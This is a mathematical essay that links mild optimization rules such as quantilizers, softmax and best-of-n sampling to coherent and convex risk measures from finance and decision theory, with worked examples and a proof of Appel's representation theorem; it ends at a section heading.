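# Axioms for mild optimization from the theory of coherent and convex risk measures

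## What is an optimizer that deliberately holds back?

Mild optimization means pursuing an objective without maximizing it. An ordinary optimizer takes a set of options and a function that scores each one, and it returns the option with the highest score. A mild optimizer uses the same function and still favours high scores, but it deliberately stops short of the maximum, often by choosing at random among the better options. Interest in the idea comes mostly from AI safety, where researchers worry about what a very capable system would do with a slightly wrong objective.

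In mathematical finance, a risk measure turns a position with an uncertain payoff into a single number, roughly the capital a bank should set aside against it. Since the late 1990s, mathematicians have classified risk measures by the axioms they obey. In a 2023 forum post, *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proved a theorem about optimizers that is, up to a change of sign, one of the central theorems in the theory of risk measures. The finance literature is large and well developed, so it may help explain how the various ways of holding back differ.

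### Why anyone would want one

People usually optimize a stand-in, or proxy, for what they care about. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare, among other examples. A proxy can track the real goal well for years and then stop tracking it once someone starts optimizing the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control.

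Suppose a planner has 100 plans, and the objective rates them 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. For 99 of the plans the rating is exactly right. The plan rated 100 is a mistake, and its true value is −100. A plan chosen at random has a true value of 48.5 on average. Choosing at random from the top half gives 71.5, and from the top fifth 80.5, which is the best this method can do. After that it goes downhill: 75.5 for the top ten, −0.5 for the top two, and −100 for the maximizer, which picks the one bad plan every time. (If the bad plan is worth −10,000, even the random choice averages −50.5 and every narrowing makes things worse, so restraint has its own limits.)

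The example puts the error at the top of the ranking by design, but selection tends to do the same, because overrating an option moves it up the ranking. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in distinguishing four ways that optimizing a proxy for a goal can fail. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is merely noisy. A basketball coach who drafts players by height, for example, gets decent players who are, on average, less good than their height suggested. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal share a cause, and raising the proxy does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a scoring model for written answers that learns to reward length because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no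 better. In extremal Goodhart, strong optimization reaches options unlike any on which people checked the proxy, where the correlation between proxy and goal may not hold. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that manipulates the proxy.

These reasons for restraint are not equally good. If the proxy equals the goal plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the goal is also normally distributed, then the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet. Its goal value will tend to be lower than its proxy value, but lower-ranked options will on average be worse, so a mild optimizer just gives up value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies this additive model and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect for normal errors. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution,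 very large errors are common enough that proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top-rated options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that, past some point, further optimization of the proxy then lowers the expected value of the goal. The case for holding back therefore depends on the errors being heavy-tailed or extremal, and weak optimization may give no sign of extremal errors.

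The most developed version of this argument for AI systems is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). It models a designer with a true reward over outcomes and an agent that receives a proxy with a limited number of bits of information about that reward. When the agent knows its environment well and fully maximizes the proxy, the proxy needs a prohibitive number of bits to keep the result above a safety threshold. This is because any particular outcome is probably unreachable in the agent's environment, so the proxy has to be accurate about an enormous number of fallback outcomes. Random behaviour is safe in the same model, but useless.

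Between the two, Marklund and colleagues find what they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalize the agent for moving away from a baseline of uninformed policies, and a parameter they interpret as optimization pressure sets the weight of the proxy relative to the penalty. If the baseline policies are not all equally good in practice, then for any information budget above zero, some combination of proxy and pressure beats the baseline. The result proves only that such a combination exists, so a designer still doesn't know how much pressure is right. The theorem about prohibitive bits also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues count this as a limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into clusters with a shared reward.

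### Options, objectives and scores

Comparing ways of holding back requires some notation. The option set X contains the things the optimizer can choose among, and it is finite unless stated otherwise. The objective f assigns each option a number, with higher numbers being better. If an option has uncertain consequences, this number is an average over them. The reference distribution ν (nu) is a probability distribution over options that describes behaviour before any optimization. A common choice for ν is the probability that a human would take each action.

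A selection rule s is a procedure that takes an objective and returns an option, or a distribution over options. Its score Q(f) is the value of f that the rule attains when given f. For a deterministic rule, s(f) is a single option and

Q(f) = f(s(f)).

If a rule randomizes, Q(f) is the expected value of f under the distribution it returns. Q(f) is max f for a full maximizer, and the mean of f under ν for a rule that ignores the objective and draws from ν.

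The score measures only the stated objective, not the true one, so a low score is not evidence that a rule is bad. With the 100 plans above, the maximizer gets the highest possible score, 100, but the worst true result.

### Five ways of holding back

Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, motivates it with the example of a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer with fraction q ranks the options by f, keeps the top ones until they make up a share q of the reference distribution ν, and draws from those in proportion to ν. If the option set is finite, the cutoff can fall in the middle of an option, and then only part of that option's probability counts. *Parametrically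 Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the cutoff as the smallest value of f that a draw from ν exceeds with probability at most q.

Softmax returns each option x with probability proportional to ν(x)·exp(βf(x)). The number β, called the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the rule favors options with high f(x). At β = 0, softmax samples from ν, and as β grows, it approaches the maximizer. The penalized agent of Marklund and colleagues follows this rule, with their optimization pressure as β.

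Satisficing is an older idea, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s to describe how people and firms decide. They look until they find something good enough and then stop. With threshold t, the rule draws from ν restricted to options worth at least t, or returns the best available option if none reaches t. MIRI presents quantilization as a way of making satisficing precise, though a quantilizer sets its threshold by rank rather than by a fixed value of f.

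Gradient ascent needs a continuous option set and a smooth objective f. It starts at some point and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction where f rises fastest, replacing x with x + η∇f(x), where η is the step size. It holds back when someone stops it after a limited number of steps. It may also miss the maximum by accident, by ending on a local peak.

Best-of-n sampling draws n options independently from ν and returns the one with the highest f. Developers use it with language models when they generate several answers to a question and keep the one a scoring model rates highest. With n = 1 it is a plain draw from ν, and with very large n it nearly always finds the best option ν can produce.

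Four of these rules work on a set of four equally likely options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. Gradient ascent does not, because discrete options have no gradient. The table shows the probability that each of the four rules returns each option, with the reference distribution and the maximizer for comparison.

| Rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from ν | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.5 |
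| Best-of-2 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 5/16 | 7/16 | 2.125 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 2.49 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Satisficing, t = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Maximizer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Best-of-2 returns the top option unless both draws miss it, which happens with probability 9/16. The remaining entries are calculated in the same way. A quantilizer whose cut splits an option falls between the rows. At q = 0.3, for example, it returns the top option with probability 5/6 and the next one otherwise, for an expected score of about 2.83.

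The scores of softmax and the quantilizer differ by less than a hundredth of a point here, but the two methods distribute probability quite differently. Softmax puts nearly two thirds of its probability on the single top option and a little on the worst. If the 3 were the one false rating in the set, softmax would choose that option more often than the quantilizer would, and the two scores would not show this difference.

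### Studying a rule through its score

We can therefore learn much more about a rule from its scores on many related objectives than from its score on one. The satisficer and the quantilizer have identical rows in the table, but their scores differ if we add 10 to every option. The options are then worth 10, 11, 12 and 13, with the same order and gaps as before. The quantilizer returns the same two options and scores 12.5. The satisficer's threshold is still 2, so it now accepts all four options and scores 11.5.

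An axiomatic approach generalizes this kind of test. It treats the rule as a black box and describes it by how its score responds to changes in the objective. This is useful when nobody can work out the procedure by inspecting its parts, as with a trained neural network, and it also lets us compare procedures that have nothing in common internally. However, it loses some information, because if two options have the same value under f, we can't tell from the score on f which one the rule returned, even if one of them is disastrous under the true objective.

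This approach to mild optimization begins with Appel's post, which was on the forum LessWrong by 10 May 2023, when a comment in another thread linked to it. Most of the post is about a generalization of utility functions that builds in worst-case reasoning, and Appel remarks that the theorem about optimizers doesn't really belong there. Appel studies Q rather than s, because s "could be anything". Suppose Q obeys four simple axioms, such as one about how the score changes when every option gains the same amount. Then the rule scores exactly as well as a full maximizer that may choose only from some fixed convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if any mixture of two members is also a member.

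Appel called this the Crappy Optimizer Theorem, warned against reading too much into it, and advised readers to take a favourite procedure other than maximization and work out how it violates the assumptions. Softmax and gradient ascent were left as exercises. The theorem also has a smaller gap, because Appel defined the score only for rules that return a single option, which excludes the quantilizer, softmax and best-of-n. In the comments, a reader suggested the natural fix of letting s return a distribution and taking the expected value of f under it, as in the definition above.

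### Restraint is not risk aversion

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues for a safety measure that sounds similar but works differently, which is to train AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility. Such systems would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. One of the paper's example utility functions is u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w), with w in dollars, which gives the sure $40 a utility of about 0.330 and the gamble an expected utility of about 0.316.

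An agent with this utility function is cautious about outcomes but does not hold back in its choice of option. Given a million options, it would look for the one with the highest expected utility and take it, even if that high rating is a mistake. A quantilizer can hold back in its choice without being cautious about outcomes. If its objective is expected dollars, it ranks the gamble, at $50, above the sure $40, and it holds back only by not always taking the top-ranked option. Forethought made much the same distinction in reply to a reader who brought up quantilizers. It said that the ideas are similar in spirit, but that diminishing marginal utility is compatible with maximizing expected utility. It added that how to train a quantilizer in practice is an open problem.

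The distinction needs care with risk measures, because finance developed them to express caution about uncertain payoffs. When the same mathematics is applied to a selection rule, the options in X replace the possible states of the market, the objective f replaces the payoff in each state, and the probabilities describe how likely the rule is to return each option.

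## What are coherent and convex risk measures?

Risk measures began as a way to decide how much capital makes a bank's uncertain position acceptable to its supervisor. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024) surveys their later use in engineering design, statistics and machine learning.

There is a finite list of states, exactly one of which will occur. A bank's position Z has a payoff in each state, which is negative if the bank loses money. The supervisor accepts some positions without extra capital, and these make up the acceptance set, A. The risk of a position, ρ(Z), is the smallest amount of cash m that makes Z + m acceptable, where Z + m pays m more than Z in every state. If ρ(Z) is 16, the bank has to add 16. If it is −2, the bank could take out 2 and the position would still be acceptable.

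One can also start from a formula for ρ and define the acceptance set as all positions with ρ(Z) ≤ 0. Föllmer and Weber (2015) switch between the two descriptions in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*. This is useful because a property that looks arbitrary as a formula is often easy to judge as a claim about which positions a supervisor should accept.

Value at Risk was the industry standard when Föllmer and Weber were writing. Under this rule, a position is acceptable if the probability of a loss is no higher than some fixed level, say 5%. Suppose a loan loses $100 with probability 4% and otherwise breaks even. It needs no capital. A loan that loses $1 million with probability 4% needs none either, because the size of a sufficiently rare loss makes no difference. If the bank makes two of the $100 loans and they default independently, the chance that at least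 one defaults is 7.84%, so the pair needs $100 of capital, although neither loan needs any by itself. Even if the bank takes half of each loan instead of one whole loan, it needs $50 of capital instead of none, so the rule penalizes it for diversifying.

### The four axioms

In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath responded to such defects by listing properties that a sensible risk measure should have. They called a risk measure "coherent" if it has all four properties below, which *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) restates.

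Monotonicity means that if Z pays at least as much as W in every state, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(W), so Z needs no more capital than W.

Under the shift axiom, ρ(Z + m) = ρ(Z) − m for any fixed amount m, so adding a dollar of cash to the position reduces the requirement by exactly a dollar. This makes ρ an amount of money and not just a ranking of positions. It also implies ρ(Z + ρ(Z)) = 0, so a bank that adds the required capital does not need to add more.

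Under the scale axiom, ρ(kZ) = kρ(Z) for any k ≥ 0, so doubling every payoff doubles the required capital. One advantage is that the required capital then doesn't depend on whether the bank counts in dollars or cents.

Subadditivity requires that ρ(Z + W) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(W), so two positions held together never need more capital than they need separately. Föllmer and Schied (2008), in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, point out that this allows a bank to decentralize by giving each trading desk its own risk limit, because the sum of the limits bounds the risk of the whole. Without subadditivity, a bank could sometimes reduce its requirement by splitting itself into separate companies, as with the two loans.

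Value at Risk satisfies every axiom except subadditivity. Expected shortfall satisfies all four, and it averages the losses in the worst tail instead of taking only the loss where the tail begins.

### The worst expected loss

None of these axioms mentions probability. The representation theorem nevertheless shows that a coherent risk measure is always a worst case over probabilities. With finitely many states, ρ is coherent exactly when there is a non-empty, closed and convex set C of probability distributions over the states such that

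ρ(Z) = max over p in C of E_p[−Z].

Here E_p[−Z] is the expected loss on Z under the distribution p, and a closed set is one that includes its boundary. C must be the same for every position, because if it could change with Z, almost any rule would fit the formula.

For example, suppose interest rates can fall, stay the same or rise, and the supervisor has two forecasts. The low forecast gives these states probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the high forecast gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Let C contain both forecasts and all mixtures of them. The expected value of a position under a mixture lies between its expected values under the two forecasts, so the supervisor only needs to check the two forecasts.

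| Position | Rates fall | No change | Rates rise | Expected value, low forecast | Expected value, high forecast | Capital ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 60 | 10 | −80 | 17 | −16 | 16 |
| W | −50 | 0 | 70 | −11 | 18 | 11 |
| Z + W | 10 | 10 | −10 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

The high forecast is bad for Z, and the low forecast is bad for W. The positions need 16 and 11 in capital separately, but they hedge each other so well that a bank holding both could withdraw 2. The combined requirement of −2 is far below the limit of 27 set by subadditivity, because no single forecast is bad for both positions.

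One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. For any single p, the expected loss satisfies all four axioms, and subadditivity holds with equality. Taking the largest expected loss over C preserves monotonicity and the shift and scale axioms. Subadditivity also still holds, but the inequality can be strict, because the worst distribution for Z + W may not be the worst for Z or for W.

Proving the other direction requires constructing C from the axioms alone. Föllmer and Schied prove a more general result with a separating hyperplane, and their argument is shorter in the coherent case. With three states, a position is a point in three-dimensional space and the acceptance set A is a region of that space. Subadditivity and the scale axiom make A a convex cone, so sums and positive multiples of acceptable positions are acceptable. By monotonicity, A contains every position that never loses money.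 A also includes its boundary, because the risk measure is a finite convex function on this space and is therefore continuous.

Let C be the set of all distributions under which every acceptable position has an expected value of at least zero. For any position Z, Z + ρ(Z) is acceptable, so E_p[Z] + ρ(Z) ≥ 0 for every p in C. This means ρ(Z) ≥ E_p[−Z], so the capital ρ(Z) is at least the worst expected loss over C.

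To show that ρ(Z) is never more than the worst expected loss over C, suppose m is any number smaller than ρ(Z). Then Z + m is not acceptable, so it lies outside A. Since A is closed and convex, a plane separates it from Z + m, and since A is also a cone, this plane can pass through the origin. The plane gives each state a weight, such that the weighted sum of payoffs is at least zero for every acceptable position and negative for Z + m. None of the weights is negative, because a position that pays 1 in a single state and nothing elsewhere is acceptable. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities, and the resulting distribution belongs to C. Under this distribution, Z + m has a negative expected value, so the expected loss on Z is greater than m. Since m can be as close to ρ(Z) as we like, the worst expected loss over C is at least ρ(Z).

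### Large positions and convex risk measures

The scale axiom is the most doubtful of the four. It implies that if a position is acceptable, a million times that position is acceptable too. Föllmer and Schied objected that very large positions may carry additional liquidity risk. For example, a bank can sell a few bonds at the market price, but selling a large share of all existing bonds pushes the price down. Subadditivity has the same problem, because setting W equal to Z gives ρ(2Z) ≤ 2ρ(Z), so a doubled position can't need more than double the capital.

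A reasonable reply is that Z is a list of final payoffs. If these already include the losses from a forced sale, then a bank with twice as many bonds holds something worse than 2Z, so the scale axiom does not apply to the comparison.

Föllmer and Weber give two further reasons for dropping the scale axiom, which this reply does not address. One is that banks can hedge only a limited amount. Suppose a supervisor accepts any position that the bank can make safe by hedging, but trading rules limit the bank to 100 futures contracts. A position that takes 80 contracts to hedge is acceptable, but twice that position is not, because it takes 160. The other is that a supervisor may define acceptability through expected utility, for example by accepting positions whose expected utility stays above a threshold. If marginal utility is strictly diminishing, the resulting risk measure violates the axiom.

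A convex risk measure keeps monotonicity and the shift axiom, and replaces the other two with convexity:

ρ(tZ + (1 − t)W) ≤ tρ(Z) + (1 − t)ρ(W) for any t between 0 and 1.

Convexity means that if a bank divides its budget between two strategies, it needs no more capital than the weighted average of what each strategy would need with the whole budget. Föllmer and Schied note that, given the shift axiom, convexity follows from the weaker requirement that a mixture never needs more capital than the riskier of its two parts. If each position receives enough cash to bring its risk to zero, this requirement implies that any mixture of the two has a risk of at most zero. Subtracting the cash from the mixture then gives the convexity inequality.

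Convexity preserves the benefit of diversification without requiring capital to be proportional to a position's size. If the empty position needs no capital, then ρ(kZ) ≥ kρ(Z) for k ≥ 1, because Z is a mixture of kZ and the empty position. Capital can therefore grow faster than the position but not more slowly. Convexity and the scale axiom together imply subadditivity, and every coherent risk measure is convex.

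### Penalties on distributions

The representation theorem has a counterpart for convex risk measures. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, Heath, and Föllmer and Schied proposed the extension independently. With finitely many states, ρ is a convex risk measure exactly when

ρ(Z) = max over all p of (E_p[−Z] − α(p))

for some penalty function α, which assigns each distribution a number or plus infinity. The maximum now runs over every distribution on the states. A distribution with a high penalty affects the capital only if the expected loss under it is large enough to outweigh the penalty, so the supervisor takes some distributions more seriously than others.

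In the interest-rate example, suppose the supervisor considers the high forecast less plausible and gives it a penalty of 10. The low forecast has a penalty of 0, a mixture of the two has a penalty of 10 times its weight on the high forecast, and every other distribution has an infinite penalty. Z then needs 16 − 10 = 6 instead of 16. The table shows what happens when the bank holds different multiples of Z.

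| Position | Capital without the penalty | Capital with the penalty | With the penalty, per unit of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Z | 8 | −2 | −4 |
| Z | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice Z | 32 | 22 | 11 |
| Ten times Z | 160 | 150 | 15 |

Half of Z is acceptable and all of Z is not, which cannot happen with a coherent measure. As the position grows, the capital per unit rises towards 16, the figure without the penalty. In general, a fixed penalty matters less as the stakes grow, so for very large positions a convex risk measure behaves almost like a coherent one whose set contains every distribution with a finite penalty.

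The penalty function also has a direct interpretation in terms of the acceptance set. The smallest penalty that works is

α(p) = the largest expected loss, under p, on any acceptable position.

In the example, a position is acceptable if its expected loss is at most 0 under the low forecast and at most 10 under the high one. These limits are the two penalties. If a supervisor accepts a position that loses 10 on average under some distribution, that distribution must have a penalty of at least 10. In the separation argument, the acceptance set is still convex but may no longer be a cone, so the separating plane may not pass through the origin, and the size of its offset gives the penalty.

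A coherent risk measure is the special case in which this smallest penalty is always either zero or infinite. Distributions with an infinite penalty can never attain the maximum, so the risk is the largest expected loss over the distributions with penalty zero, which make up the set C.

To see that nothing in between is possible, suppose that some acceptable position has a positive expected loss under p. The scale axiom makes every multiple of that position acceptable as well, and the expected losses on these multiples grow without limit, so α(p) is infinite. If there is no such position, the largest expected loss is zero, which the empty position attains. (Other penalty functions can produce the same ρ. For instance, a small penalty on a distribution in the interior of C may change nothing, because some distribution on the boundary always gives a loss at least as large.)

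Between these extremes, there are many ways to penalize distributions gradually. For example, the entropic risk measure uses a multiple of the KL divergence from a reference distribution, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The theorem needs an additional continuity assumption only if there are infinitely many states, because the acceptance set may then not include its boundary.

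### The same result in decision theory

Economists had reached the coherent case more than a decade earlier, while trying to explain how people bet when they don't know the odds. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal version 1989) begins with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Another holds 100 balls, each black or red, in an unknown proportion. People bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and win $100 if they are right. They tend not to care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the urn with the known proportion.

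No single probability can account for these preferences. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on black must think the chance of black in the unknown urn is below one half. The same person prefers the known urn when betting on red, so they must think the chance of red is below one half too. Both chances can't be below one half, because they add up to one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that such a person considers a set C of probability distributions and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set:

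value of Z = min over p in C of E_p[u(Z)],

where u is the person's utility function. If the unknown urn could contain anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls, then a bet on either colour has a worst-case chance of winning of 40%, against 50% for the known urn. With utility equal to dollars, these bets are worth $40 and $50. This is maxmin expected utility, since the person picks the option whose minimum is highest.

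Most of the axioms behind this rule are standard, such as transitive preferences, but two are more distinctive. Certainty-independence means that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome. Uncertainty aversion means that a random mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red in the unknown urn wins with probability one half, whatever the urn contains, so the coin toss raises the worst case from $40 to $50.

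These axioms correspond closely to the financial ones. Mixing an option with a sure outcome shrinks and shifts its payoffs, so certainty-independence gives the scale and shift axioms. Uncertainty aversion gives subadditivity after a change of sign. One lemma in the proof is in effect the theorem for coherent risk measures. It was also proved by separation, thirteen years before the paper by Artzner and colleagues. Peter Huber had used the same representation in robust statistics, and Föllmer and Schied acknowledge the connection. Gilboa and Schmeidler also prove that the closed convex set C is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. Given the utility function, a complete record of someone's preferences would therefore determine C.

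The theorem shows only that the person chooses as if taking a worst case over C, so the person need not have C in mind. The set could represent beliefs that are too vague for a single probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that it could also be the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case their axioms support Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

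Convex risk measures have a counterpart in decision theory too. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterize people who value options by

min over all p of (E_p[u(Z)] + c(p)),

where c(p) is a penalty that works like α(p). Such variational preferences include maxmin expected utility and the multiplier preferences that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced and that macroeconomists use widely.

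The economists' generalization differs from maxmin by weakening certainty-independence. Suppose someone compares two options after mixing each with the same sure outcome in the same proportion. Replacing that outcome with another sure outcome, without changing the proportion, must not reverse the preference. Changing the proportion may reverse it, because this changes how much is at stake. So this generalization, like the financial one, keeps the shift axiom and drops the scale axiom.

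### From the bank to the optimizer

A bank and a bettor have in common that they don't choose the state. They choose a position, then the market or the urn determines what it pays, and a cautious valuation prepares for a bad distribution. An optimizer picks the option itself. If it can choose any distribution in C, it will choose the one under which the expected value of its objective f is highest. Its score is then

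Q(f) = max over p in C of E_p[f],

which is the form that the theorem in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* gives to the score. Comparing this with the formula for a coherent risk measure gives

Q(f) = ρ(−f).

The objective takes the place of the bank's loss, and the optimizer looks for exactly the distribution that the bank fears. The penalized version works in the same way. If choosing the distribution p costs the optimizer α(p), the most it can attain is

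V(f) = max over all p of (E_p[f] − α(p)),

which is ρ(−f) for a convex risk measure ρ.

The minus sign has to go inside the brackets. Suppose Z's payoffs of 60, 10 and −80 are now the ratings of three options, and the optimizer can choose among them with the low forecast's probabilities, the high forecast's probabilities or any mixture of the two. It chooses the low forecast's probabilities and scores 17, the highest expected rating available, which is ρ(−Z). Putting the minus sign outside gives −ρ(Z) = −16, the lowest expected rating in the set. An investor or a bettor at Ellsberg's urns takes this minimum, but an optimizer takes the maximum. With the sign inside, the axioms translate as follows.

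| Axiom | Capital ρ | Score Q |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≥ W in every state, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(W) | If f ≥ g at every option, Q(f) ≥ Q(g) |
| Shift | ρ(Z + m) = ρ(Z) − m | Q(f + m) = Q(f) + m |
| Scale, for k ≥ 0 | ρ(kZ) = kρ(Z) | Q(kf) = kQ(f) |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + W) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(W) | Q(f + g) ≤ Q(f) + Q(g) |

The same mathematics has opposite practical meanings for a bank and an optimizer. A larger set C gives the bank more scenarios to guard against, so it needs more capital, but it gives the optimizer more freedom. If C contains every distribution, the bank is as cautious as possible and must cover its largest possible loss, while the optimizer is a full maximizer. If C contains only the reference distribution ν, the bank covers its average loss and the optimizer scores the average of f under ν, as if it had ignored the objective. Likewise, a heavy penalty on a distribution lets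 the bank guard against it less and discourages the optimizer from choosing it.

Some applications of risk measures involve both a choice and a worst case. In one of Royset's examples, an engineer decides how many days to test each of the 12 components of an electrical substation before installation, without knowing how long any will last. The risk measure applies to the component lifetimes, and the engineer chooses the testing days to make the risk small. In the analysis of a mild optimizer, C contains distributions over the optimizer's choices, like the testing days. Uncertainty about consequences, like the lifetimes, enters only through f.

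## When does an optimizer's score behave like a coherent risk measure?

If an optimizer maximizes over a fixed set of distributions, its score obeys the axioms for coherent risk measures. Appel's theorem gives the converse, deriving the set from the axioms. The table lists the theorem's four axioms and the counterpart of each for a bank. The axioms apply to all objectives f and g, every constant m and every k ≥ 0.

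| Axiom | Condition on the score | Counterpart for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Q(f + m) = Q(f) + m | A dollar of extra losses in every state adds a dollar of capital |
| Scale | Q(kf) = kQ(f) | Doubling a position doubles its capital |
| Subadditivity | Q(f + g) ≤ Q(f) + Q(g) | Two positions together need no more capital than they need apart |
| Zero bound | If f ≤ 0 at every option, Q(f) ≤ 0 | A position that never loses money needs no capital |

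When Q obeys all four, there is a non-empty, closed and convex set C of probability distributions over the options such that, for every f,

Q(f) = max over p in C of E_p[f].

Conversely, every score of this form obeys the four axioms.

The zero bound replaces monotonicity in the definition of a coherent risk measure, and the two are equivalent given the remaining axioms. *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2000) also uses the zero bound. Delbaen, one of the four people who introduced coherent risk measures, found ρ(−Z) more convenient to work with than ρ(Z), and the paper's conditions for ρ(−Z) match the middle column of the table line by line. The paper also proves the representation as a largest expected value, so Appel's theorem, with the same signs, was in the finance literature 23 years before the post. Appel reached it through the theory of ultradistributions,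 which are closed convex sets of distributions from which one takes the most favourable member, and did not mention risk measures.

### Why an optimizer might obey the axioms

In *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, Appel offers the axioms as properties that any good optimizer would plausibly have. The shift and scale axioms reflect that a utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary. Rating plans from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100 does not change the plans, so it shouldn't change how well an optimizer does, apart from the units. Both axioms constrain only the score, so a rule can obey them while returning one option for f and another for 2f, as long as the two options have the same value under f.

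A maximizer's score is subadditive because a single choice has to serve both objectives, so the best total can't exceed the sum of the best scores on each objective separately. Suppose someone choosing a flat gives points for a short commute and for low rent. A central flat gets 9 for its commute and 2 for its rent, a suburban flat gets 3 and 8, and a flat in between gets 6 and 6. The best commute score and the best rent score add up to 17, but the person can only live in one flat, and the highest total for any one flat is 12.

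This argument is weaker for a rule that isn't a maximizer. Suppose a rule always returns the second-best of three options. One objective gives the first option 1 point and the others 0, and another gives the second option 1 point and the others 0. The rule scores 0 on each. The sum of the two objectives gives the options 1, 1 and 0, so the rule scores 1 on the sum. This violates subadditivity, though the rule obeys the other three axioms. A hill-climbing method can also violate subadditivity if the sum of two objectives has fewer local peaks than either part. Subadditivity is therefore a substantial assumption about a limited optimizer, although it sounds like a truism.

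### The proof

Appel's proof in *Infrafunctions Proofs* derives monotonicity, convexity and the effect of constants from the four axioms, then uses an earlier theorem about ultradistributions to get the representation. The whole argument is elementary when the option set is finite. An objective on n options is a list of n numbers, so Q assigns a number to each point of an n-dimensional space.

Suppose first that f ≤ g at every option. Then f − g is never positive, so subadditivity and the zero bound give

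Q(f) = Q(g + (f − g)) ≤ Q(g) + Q(f − g) ≤ Q(g).

This property, called monotonicity, makes Q continuous when combined with the shift axiom. If f and g differ by at most ε at every option, then f ≤ g + ε, so Q(f) ≤ Q(g) + ε, and the same holds with f and g exchanged. An error of at most ε at every option therefore changes the score by at most ε.

Subadditivity and the scale axiom give convexity. For any t between 0 and 1,

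Q(tf + (1 − t)g) ≤ Q(tf) + Q((1 − t)g) = tQ(f) + (1 − t)Q(g).

The graph of a convex function has a supporting hyperplane at every point, which is a flat surface that touches the graph there and never rises above it. In one dimension, it is a straight line that touches a bowl-shaped curve from below. So for each objective f there are weights w(x), one for each option, such that every objective g satisfies

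Q(g) ≥ Q(f) + w·g − w·f,

where w·g is short for the sum of w(x)g(x) over all options.

These weights turn out to be probabilities. By the scale axiom, setting g = 2f makes the left side 2Q(f), so the inequality becomes Q(f) ≥ w·f. Setting g = 0 makes the left side 0, so Q(f) ≤ w·f. Therefore Q(f) = w·f, and the inequality reduces to Q(g) ≥ w·g for every g.

Let g be −1 at one option x and 0 everywhere else. The zero bound gives Q(g) ≤ 0, so −w(x) ≤ 0. Since x was arbitrary, no weight is negative. The scale axiom gives Q(0) = 0, and the shift axiom then gives Q(m) = m for any constant objective m. Taking m = 1 shows that the weights sum to at most 1, and taking m = −1 shows that they sum to at least 1.

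Finally, let C be the set of all distributions p for which E_p[g] ≤ Q(g) for every g. Each inequality defines a closed convex set of distributions, so their intersection C is closed and convex. No member of C gives f an expected value above Q(f). The weights w belong to C and give exactly Q(f), so Q(f) is the maximum of E_p[f] over C.

Conversely, a largest expected value satisfies the shift and scale axioms and subadditivity for the same reasons that a coherent risk measure does. It satisfies the zero bound because an average of nonpositive numbers can't be positive.

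If f has only one supporting hyperplane, the weight w(x) is the rate at which the score rises as f(x) increases. For example, the quantilizer with q = 1/2 scored 2.5 on the four equally likely options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. Raising the value of the best option from 3 to 3.1 raises the score to 2.55, so the weight of that option is 0.05/0.1 = 1/2. Someone who sees only the scores can therefore work out which member of C attains the maximum.

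With infinitely many options, it is harder to prove that a supporting hyperplane exists, and the weights may not form an ordinary probability distribution. Delbaen's general theorem yields probabilities that are only finitely additive, so the probability of an infinite union of disjoint events can be larger than the sum of their probabilities. An extra continuity condition, the Fatou property, lets one use ordinary probabilities instead. The problem doesn't arise for continuous objectives on a compact option set, such as an interval with its endpoints, and most of Appel's post is about this setting.

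### Two of the axioms are enough

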